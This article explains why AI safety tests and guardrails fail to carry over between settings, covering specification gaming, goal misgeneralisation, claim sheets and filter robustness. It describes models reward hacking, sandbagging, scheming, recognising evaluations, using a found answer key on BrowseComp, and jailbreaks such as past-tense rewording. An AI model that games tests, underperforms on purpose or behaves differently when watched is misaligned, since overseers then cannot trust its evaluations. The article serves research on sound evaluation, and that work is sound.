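# Evaluation brittleness: why AI safety tests and guardrails that hold in one setting fail in another

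## What a passed safety test shows and what it leaves open

An AI safety evaluation, or safety test, is a fixed procedure that runs an AI system on chosen inputs and scores what it does, to support a claim about its safety. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and buyers and regulators read the scores. Evaluation brittleness means that a test's result does not carry over to a different setting. Guardrails have the same weakness. A guardrail is anything developers put in place to stop unwanted behaviour: a refusal trained into the model, a filter on its inputs or outputs, a rule about which actions need permission, or a sandbox, which is a computer environment where the model can act without affecting anything outside.

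The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the research, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in the real world. Part of the gap exists because models can reach the right answer on many benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed set of tasks) by a shortcut. But better measurement of the same tasks would not close the gap. In one study it describes, researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers got round trained refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

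Safety tests examine two properties. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it usually does it, and a disposition (often called a "propensity") is what it tends to do. A model passes a capability test by failing at something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack. But it might have done better with a better prompt, or it might have held back, which is called sandbagging and has been observed in experiments. A model passes a disposition test by behaving well, but it may behave worse in other settings. A refusal is evidence about disposition and hardly any about capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little further training can get it to do the task well in little time compared with learning it from scratch. By that definition, a model that refuses every request for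 malicious code may still be capable of writing it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets later. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a simple example. A model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job was 70% accurate there, but the same model was 61% accurate in Maryland. The shift may be larger for a language model. For example, a company may test an assistant on questions typed into a chat window, and customers may then run it as an agent, a model that acts over many steps through tool calls such as running a command or querying a database. The chat test cannot show whether an assistant that learned to refuse harmful typed questions will also refuse when the harm arises several tool calls into a task.

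Safety benchmarks rarely address this problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known types of risk with triggers fixed in advance. They placed just five in the category for documented machine-learning problems that safety testers tend to neglect, such as distribution shift.

### A test is a specification

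In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system towards whatever earns it more reward. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

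This is the classic case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designer intended. When a model does this to its own score or training reward, it is usually called reward hacking. In the boat case, the researchers had assumed that points would reflect finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability. The score was both the agent's reward and the researchers' measurement, and the mistaken assumption made it unreliable for both. Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that the agent was a better racer than a human.

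Goodhart's law describes the general problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law has four variants, which differ in how the measure diverges from the goal, but the boat example shows the basic mechanism. Ordinary players who score well also tend to finish the race, because competent driving produces both results. An optimiser also searches for points in ways that no ordinary player would try, and some of these leave the race unfinished. Krakovna and colleagues add that a good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A flawed specification can therefore look adequate for years and fail when the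 system improves.

A safety test is a specification in the same sense. People want to know whether a system is safe in use, but nobody can observe that in advance. So a tester writes a set of cases and a scoring rule, and treats passing them as a stand-in for being safe in use. The scoring rule may count the wrong thing, as in the boat race, or the cases may leave out situations that matter.

An accurate test score does not necessarily support the claim that a tester draws from it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, argues that a score supports a claim about a model only through a warrant, a reason to think that the score tracks the property in question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes the kinds of reason that a tester might offer. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the relevant domain, predictive validity whether the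 scores support claims about later behaviour, and ecological validity whether they support claims about behaviour in deployment. A benchmark can lack all three even if it gives the same score every time.

Some evidence suggests that safety benchmark scores are weakly linked to the concepts they are supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often agree only weakly on how they rank models. The models may differ too little for any test to rank them. Otherwise, at least one benchmark in such a pair is measuring something besides the concept in its label, and a buyer's choice of "safest" model depends on which benchmark the buyer consulted. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers call such results an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", because a benchmark measures resistance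 to specific prompts.

### Wrong coverage, and optimising for the pass

A passed safety test can mislead even when nobody has exploited it, because it may have covered the wrong situations. For example, a developer might check refusals in English while customers write in a language that was rare in the training data, where safeguards are sometimes easier to get around. A pass can also mislead because something has optimised for it. A developer may tune the system until it passes the test cases, a training process may reinforce whatever raises the score, or the model itself may find a way to satisfy the scorer.

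Car crash testing offers a well-measured example. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for crash protection, introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Over the next four years 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS engineers also ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). One would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and the door opened.

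Some of the difference between the two sides has innocent causes. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side, and in two of the cars the differences were small enough to be normal variation between tests. But the RAV4 did well when IIHS ran an older test, with a 40% overlap, on its passenger side. Regulators or raters in right-hand-drive countries run that older test on their driver's side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so these results are what one would expect if manufacturers were building to the tests.

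The manufacturers hadn't cheated. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that it had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if this meant improving more vehicles quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a poor-rated one, after adjustment for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. So the rating remained a useful measure of driver protection even after it became a target, but it was no longer much of a guide to how well the front passenger was protected. In response, the institute began testing the passenger side as well. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that in the first group tested, ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. By 2023, virtually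 every vehicle the institute tested was rated good on both sides.

Brittleness of this kind counts as specification gaming on a broad reading of the term. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of training environment as part of a task's specification, alongside the reward, and they include flaws caused by assumptions the designer didn't notice making. A safety test without agent tasks has this sort of flaw. A model that passes the test and then deletes a customer's database has satisfied the specification as written but not its purpose.

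The objection is that gaming needs somebody or something to do it. If a developer never saw the test or trained on anything like it, and the model cannot tell it from ordinary work, then nothing pushed the behaviour towards a pass, and the test is just a bad sample of the situations that matter. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because the remedies differ. A tester can repair a bad sample by adding the missing cases, and the old cases remain useful. But if something is optimising for a pass, it will optimise for the added cases too once it has access to them, so the tester has to keep some cases apart from everything used to build or tune the system (a held-out test). It is therefore better to use "gaming" only for passes that a developer, a training process or a model has optimised for, and "brittleness" for the whole class of results that fail to carry over. A rough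 check for gaming is to ask whether the system would have behaved differently if the test had been different, as the RAV4 very probably would have.

Goal misgeneralisation looks much like gaming from the outside, because in both a competent system pursues the wrong thing, but the two differ in the feedback the system gets during training. The boat agent got the wrong feedback, since it earned points for circling. In goal misgeneralisation the feedback is right, but the system learns some other goal that happens to agree with it in every training situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the standard example, in which an agent earns reward if and only if it collects a coin, and the coin always lies at the end of the game level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

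Shah and colleagues built a version of the problem that shows how a test would miss it. Their agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields bring no reward, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and then ran it for 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later on, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, had met monster-free stretches in training and behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. A test that stopped at 25 steps could hardly have told the two agents apart. Language models make the same sort of mistake. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter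 model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns before doing a sum. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one, which several goals satisfy on the training data. This distinction depends on what counts as part of the specification. The coin game is correctly specified if only its reward counts, but underspecified if its levels count too, because every level put the coin at the end. The second view is more useful to a tester because a test can be underspecified in the same way. Even if no model exploits the test, its cases may fail to distinguish a safe model from one that is safe only in those cases.

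### Splitting the gap between test and use

Part of the gap between test and use is plain arithmetic. Sort everything that a system may meet into situations, for instance chat and agent tasks. Let w be the share of each situation and p the rate at which the system fails in it, and mark both with T for the test or U for use. The overall failure rate is then r_T = Σ w_T p_T in the test and r_U = Σ w_U p_U in use. Now consider Σ w_U p_T, the failure rate of a system that behaves exactly as it did in the test but meets situations in the proportions of real use. Subtracting this quantity from r_U, and r_T from this quantity, splits the gap into two sums:

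r_U − r_T = Σ (w_U − w_T) p_T + Σ w_U (p_U − p_T)

The sum with p_T outside the brackets is the mix term, the effect of a changed mix of situations. The sum with w_U outside the brackets is the behaviour term. It is nonzero either because the model has changed since the test, through further training or replacement by a newer version, or because the same model acts differently when tested, which it can do once it can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

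Economists have long used this split, which they call the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two hospitals, one of which has a lower death rate. That hospital's patients may be easier to treat, or its care may be better, and a health department that wants to improve the other hospital needs to know which.

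The numbers in the following table are invented. The test is almost entirely chat, but agent tasks make up nearly a third of the work in deployment.

| | Share in test | Share in use | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in use, same behaviour | Failure rate in use, agent failures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Agent tasks | 1% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
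| Overall | | | 0.3% | 6.1% | 12.1% |

A system can fail 0.3% of the time under test and about 6.1% of the time in use, even though its behaviour is the same in both, because the mix of tasks is different. If its failure rate on agent tasks then doubles, its total failure rate in use rises to 12.1%. That is 11.8 percentage points above the test result, of which 5.8 come from the change in task mix and 6.0 from the change in behaviour.

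Repeating the old test would barely reveal the doubling, because the score would only move from 0.3% to 0.5%. With 1,000 cases, the test contains ten agent tasks, so the tester would expect four failures among them instead of two. An unchanged model would fail four or more of them about one time in eight by chance.

Quintero and colleagues point out that the split depends on which change is made first. The formula above changes the mix first and then the behaviour. If agent failures double first, while the mix is still 99 to 1, the behaviour term shrinks to 0.2 points and the mix term grows to 11.6, but the total is the same. Each change increases the other's effect, because the failures doubled in the situation that had become common, and no rule of arithmetic assigns that joint effect to one cause. A statement such as "half the gap comes from the model" therefore means little unless the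 order is given.

The result also depends on how the tester sorts the situations. If agent tasks run longer in use than in the test, the agent failure rate may rise with no change in the model, and the change in the mix of tasks will show up in the behaviour term. Technical settings can have the same effect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that small changes to the prompt, the token budget (how much text the model may process) or the scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) can easily flip a reported result. A tester who leaves these settings out of the description of a situation will wrongly attribute their effects to the model.

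A failure rate also does not distinguish a small failure from a disaster. The same paper compares a coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. A tally of completed tasks counts the two alike. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Their own proposal deals with frequency. It multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by the share of such requests in real conversations, which is the product w_U p_T for that situation. In testing, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had failure rates of 2.2% on self-harm and 4.9% on hate and toxicity, a little over a twofold difference. When weighted by how often each kind of request appeared in a collection of real chats, the estimates are about 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 queries,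 a sixfold difference.

All of this assumes that the test includes some cases of every situation. Cai and colleagues stress that one can compare failure rates only where test and use overlap, and their version of the formula has a separate term for situations that are rare or absent in the original data. In the invented example, agent tasks made up 1% of the test. If the test had included none, the measured failure rate would have been 0.1%, and there would have been no p_T for agent tasks to put into the formula. Reweighting the results could not have supplied one.

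## State the claim the test supports and the conditions it needs

A tester should write down which situations a result covers before anyone relies on it. "The model passed" doesn't specify those situations, and it is nearly impossible to refute, because after an accident the developer can always reply that the test concerned something else. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "contract" for a better kind of statement, a description of how a model will behave that someone can prove false with specially designed inputs.

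Suppose a software company wants to give its engineers a coding agent. The contract might say that build 4.1 of the agent, working in a copy of a code repository with no network access, will change or delete files outside its assigned folder in fewer than 1.5% of tasks. The claim would cover tasks of up to two hours, set by the company's own engineers, from October to December 2026. Anyone with the logs could check whether it was true.

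Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sorts such details into five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The object is the whole system, including its prompt and tools, since a model and a product built on it can behave differently. For example, sellers of legal-research software once advertised it as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because it retrieved its material from trusted databases. They only had grounds for a claim about that component, but they made one about the whole product. Researchers then tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The population has to be a rule for which cases belong, because two tests can both contain "legal tasks" and share nothing else.

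Testers easily forget the sampling settings. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that decisions flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A tester who asks each question once may therefore record a refusal when the next attempt would have produced a harmful answer. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

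### Drawing from one barrel and using another

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, compares safety testing to drawing from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A can give a statistical guarantee about further draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B. Suppose the tester picks 600 tasks at random from the thousands that the company's engineers submitted in August, and the agent strays outside its folder in three of them. A 95% confidence interval for the rate over all the August tasks runs from 0.1% to 1.5%. That interval doesn't apply to customers' tasks or, strictly speaking, to September's. It would not hold for August either if all 600 tasks had come from three projects, because tasks within a project resemble one another. Many testers don't calculate an interval at all. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 445 benchmark articles found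 that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

People infer from one barrel to another all the time, and Arbital accepts that they are often right. Electrons before and after 1 January 2017 are strictly two barrels, but nobody expects their mass to differ. The inference becomes doubtful when there is a specific reason to expect a difference. There is little reason to expect one in September tasks from the same engineers, but there is in bug reports from the public, because strangers write them and some may plant instructions for the agent.

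More tests of the same kind do not settle such a doubt. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green and, equally well, the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date cannot separate the two hypotheses. In the same way, a clean record on August tasks fits both "the agent respects folder boundaries" and "the agent respects folder boundaries when no stranger has written the instructions". To separate these, the tester can sample some bug-report tasks, or add text from strangers to August tasks while keeping everything else the same. Reynolds also counts background knowledge about which differences matter, and replication on a new system, site or period, as evidence that can help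 separate them.

Arbital's main concern is a larger change in conditions, from a weak AI system to a much more capable one. A system that aims to produce smiles may please its users while it has few other options, then drug them once it can. A system whose aims differ from its developers' may behave well until they can no longer correct it, which the article calls a "treacherous turn". Other parts of the system may also malfunction when run with far more computing power.

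The philosopher John Danaher has described an objection to such scenarios, which is that rigorous testing in a confined environment should reveal whether an AI is friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied with a story about a con man. Someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test this person by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An honest person would hand them over, but so would a con man. In the terms of probability theory:

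odds of "safe" against "pretending" after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | pretending)

If a safe system and one that only pretends to be safe would both always pass the test, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand passes don't change the odds that the tested system is safe.

Danaher finds this troubling because it seems to mean that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. But the argument covers only the short-term outward behaviour of a system that can work out what its testers hope to see. If a system that was pretending would sometimes slip, because it cannot always tell when someone is watching, then passing a test is some evidence against a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky also allows for other evidence, such as a record of the system's reasoning from before it could have learned to hide anything. The disagreement is then about what kind of system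 is being tested, which the tester has to establish by some means other than the passes.

### Equal scores, different models

A developer who repeats the same training procedure can get a model that behaves differently. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

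A simple model of an epidemic, also from D'Amour and colleagues, shows how this happens. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%. Measuring the fit to early data more accurately would not show which forecast is right. A held-out score has the same limitation when two models differ only on inputs that the held-out set lacks.

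Safety training doesn't remove the differences between separately trained models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 25 mixtures of training data and trained three models on each, varying only the seed. They then gave every model the same safety training under two further seeds, which made 150 models, and measured how often each failed to refuse some 3,200 adversarial prompts. Two safety-trained copies of the same original model failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained separately on the same data, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. The same attack worked best on both models in only 27% of separately trained pairs.

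So a developer who retrains a model from the same recipe should not assume that it will have the same weak points. The old results are still somewhat useful, because the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a second model, trained separately on the same data, only about 7% less often. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and the figures may differ at that scale. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that shorter training runs vary too. In its most extreme case, the same further training gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

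A claim should name the exact trained model, and the tester should add cases that could reveal differences between models that score about the same on the main test. D'Amour and colleagues suggest scoring subgroups separately, shifting the inputs in a chosen way, or changing one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output and checking whether it does.

### Construct, ecological and inference validity

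*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways an evaluation can mislead into failures of construct, ecological and inference validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the property the tester has in mind. Suppose a refusal test counts any reply that opens with an apology as safe. A model that apologises and then explains how to make a weapon will pass, so the test measures whether the model apologises rather than whether it refuses.

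Ecological validity is the match between the test setting and real use. On this point, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic checked a model's internal activity for signs that it had recognised an evaluation. These signs appeared in about 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding actions, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This shows that the test differed from ordinary use in a way the model could detect, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently in the test.

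Inference validity concerns whether a measurement, even an accurate one, supports the conclusion drawn from it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme, meaning not to act covertly against their developers' wishes. The models took fewer covert actions in tests after training, but they also became more aware of being tested. When the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert actions increased. The results support the claim that training reduced covert actions in these tests, but they don't establish that it will reduce them as much in deployment, because part of the improvement may have depended on the models recognising the test.

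A test setting that changes a model's behavior undermines some claims more than others. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in deployment is 25%. The test still correctly shows that the model can scheme, but it wrongly suggests that the model stays within the limit.

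People can also draw a wrong conclusion by combining two sound results. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Neither figure covers drafts that leave out the controlling case. If the tool omits that case on 20% of requests and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective even though both figures are accurate. A company would make the same mistake if it combined a model's refusal score with its own test of file permissions and concluded that its coding agent was safe.

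In some fields, a tester can validate a new test against a trusted older one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves this check out of its review because no established standard exists for properties such as situational awareness. Without this check, a claim depends more on the argument connecting it to the test score.

### What each kind of evaluation takes for granted

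The simplest evaluation runs a model as it stands and scores what it does. The procedure does not correct a model for giving a false impression, so a model that recognises the test and has some reason to pass can give whatever answers will achieve that. The result is therefore trustworthy only if the model is not gaming the test. More tests of the same kind cannot establish this, since a gaming model would pass them as well. Making the tests more realistic helps, but there is a limit in principle. A cautious model could behave well by default until it saw something that no tester could produce, such as the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them together.

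When testing for a capability, the tester can train the model on the task first. Training on worked examples of the same kind as the test items corrects deliberate failures along with all others. To keep failing, the model would have to influence how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking and looks very difficult in ordinary set-ups. When people can grade a solution but cannot write one, they have to use reinforcement learning instead. A model can defeat this more easily through exploration hacking, which means never attempting the action that would succeed, so that the training has nothing to reward.

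| Kind of evaluation | What it can support | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model as it stands | Claims about capability or disposition | The model is not gaming the test |
| Train it by reinforcement on the task, then test | Claims about capability | The model does not avoid the actions that would succeed |
| Train it on worked examples, then test on similar items | Claims about capability | The model cannot steer its own training |
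| Examine its internal workings | Perhaps claims about disposition | The testers understand what they find, which nobody can yet verify reliably |

Training a model to do something doesn't show whether it is disposed to do it, because it may never have done it without the training. The most robust tests available therefore support claims about what a model can do, while claims about what it will do depend on the assumption that it isn't gaming the test.

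*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds the assumptions that the testers have thought of the relevant threats, that they have brought out the model's full ability, and that a model that fails their stand-in tasks also cannot do the dangerous thing itself. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain capability, and can in principle assess misuse if the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. It says evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, reliably forecast those of later models, or give robust assurance about a system that acts on its own aims.

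Barnett and Thiergart's best evidence concerns the upper limit of a model's abilities. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that training on worked examples can always close this gap, because nobody has examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered. That seems right for abilities beyond the human range, but the objection is weaker where experts can already do the task.

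The 2024 paper raised only the possibility that a sophisticated system might recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect later findings that show this happening. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. This weakens even the claim about minimum capabilities, which the 2024 paper treated as conclusive, because the correct answers proved that the model could find an answer key but not that it could have done the research. Researchers can now look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, and suppress its reasoning about tests to see what changes. These experiments can show that a "no gaming" assumption is false, but they cannot yet confirm that it is true, because a model with that reasoning suppressed is still taking a test.

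### A claim sheet for a coding agent

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. A company can do something similar for itself on one page, as in the sheet below for the invented coding agent.

**Claim:** Build 4.1 changes or deletes files outside its assigned folder in fewer than 1.5% of tasks, under the conditions listed.

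The evidence comes from 600 tasks that the tester drew at random from those the company's engineers submitted in August 2026. The tester ran build 4.1 once on each task and compared the files before and after. Three tasks showed a violation (0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.5%).

**Not claimed:** That the agent is unable to leave its folder, or that any violation will be minor.

| Condition | Held fixed in the test | What would void it |
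|---|---|---|
| System | Build 4.1 with its current prompt and supporting software | Further training, retraining from the same recipe, or an edited prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Command line in a copy of the repository, with no network and no passwords | A new tool, network access, or a password left where the agent can read it |
| Users | The company's own engineers | Tasks from customers, or text by outsiders in the agent's input |
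| Length | Up to two hours and 200 tool calls | A higher limit on either |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, one run per task | Another temperature, or automatic retries, which give the agent more chances to stray |
| Scoring | Comparison of files before and after | A kind of damage that the comparison misses, such as a file changed and then restored |
| No gaming | Assumed; nobody has compared the agent's behaviour in live repositories | Evidence that it acts differently when it recognises a copy |
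| Period | October to December 2026, with a mix of tasks like August's | The end of December, or a marked change in the mix |

When a condition no longer holds, the claim lapses until somebody gathers new evidence, though the agent may still be safe. If the conditions are too narrow, the claim will lapse so often that people stop reading the sheet, so the conditions that change frequently are worth widening. For instance, the tester could run the same tasks at several temperatures and, if the violation rate barely changed, replace "temperature 0.7" with a range.

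The "no gaming" row is the weakest because it records an assumption the company has no evidence for. The company could run the agent in a few live repositories, with backups and a person approving each deletion, and compare the violations it attempts there with those it attempts in the copies. The agent might still recognise the approval step. Until the company has made a comparison like this, the claim should include the words "in copies of repositories".

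## Test guardrails on inputs and actions they were not tuned on

A claim sheet lists the conditions that would void a result, but a tester still has to find out which of them matter by changing one at a time and rerunning the test. Filters and trained refusals both learn from examples, so guardrails are most likely to fail under changes that the developers' examples did not cover.

### How filters and refusals learn

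A filter model sits beside the main model and labels messages as safe or unsafe. Most filters are themselves language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. Training adjusts the filter to reduce a quantity called the loss. For examples x with correct labels y, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. The loss falls when the filter becomes more confident in the right labels, whatever its grounds. Suppose that most of the unsafe examples name a weapon and most of the safe ones don't. A filter that reacts to the names of weapons will have nearly as low a loss as one that responds to what the person is trying to do. In use, it will block a history student and let through a dangerous request that names no weapon.

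Refusal training has the same weakness. Developers often use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. In a common method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(Δ_safe − Δ_unsafe))

Each Δ is the change in the log-probability of that response since training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one, but the formula does not require the model to learn why one is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) builds on earlier research which found that safety training often acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. If a model has mostly learned how to begin a refusal, there is little reason to expect this to carry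 over to tool calls, which have no opening sentence.

### Filters on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The overall score doesn't show this drop because only a tenth of the prompts were new.

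Qwen3Guard caught 82% of all the harmful prompts, which works out at about nine in ten of the published ones but only about a third of the new ones. The mix of cases therefore doesn't explain its drop. It could explain some of a drop like this for a filter that lets most prompts through, because all but ten of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 60% of the published ones.

Young offers two explanations. The filter may have overfitted to the style of the published collections, where prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while most of the new prompts do not. Or there may have been contamination, with the published prompts and their answers included in the filter's training data. The study can't show which explanation is right, and Young accepts that the new prompts may differ in other ways. A tester could separate the two by writing fresh prompts in the style of the published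 ones. A score that stayed near 91% would mean the filter had learned the style, while a much lower score would probably mean it had memorised the published prompts.

Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get through, and all of them are single messages in English, so the 33.8% is not an estimate of how often the filter would succeed in real use. Because there are so few prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, but this is small compared with the 57-point drop.

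It seems better to judge filters by their scores on new prompts and on harmless ones than by how little their scores drop on new prompts. Young concludes that buyers should judge filters mainly by how well they generalise. By that standard the best of the ten is IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. But both scores are poor, and it got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. IBM's larger filter, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, looks like the strongest candidate on the scores themselves, with 88% on harmless prompts but only 46.9% on new ones.

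A filter's accuracy can also depend on its template, the standard instructions that tell it what to judge and how to answer. Young tested the same prompts in seven different templates. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one percentage point. But stability under one kind of change is weak evidence of stability under others. Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five filters across templates, yet it had the largest drop of any filter on new prompts. This result counts against Young's suggestion that stability across templates may be a sign of good generalisation.

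Two of the filters sometimes answered harmful requests instead of labelling them. This happened in 13.6% of responses for one filter and 11.1% for the other, and a tally of "safe" and "unsafe" labels would miss it. Young thinks it probably happens because developers built these filters from general chat models, and some prompts bring back the old behaviour. Testers should count outputs that are neither label and read some of them.

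### Chat filters on agent records

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, shows that a chat filter can fail when a company reuses it to guard an agent. The paper's test set has 500 records of agents at work, averaging about nine turns each. Half of the records are unsafe, meaning that the agent did something unsafe at some point.

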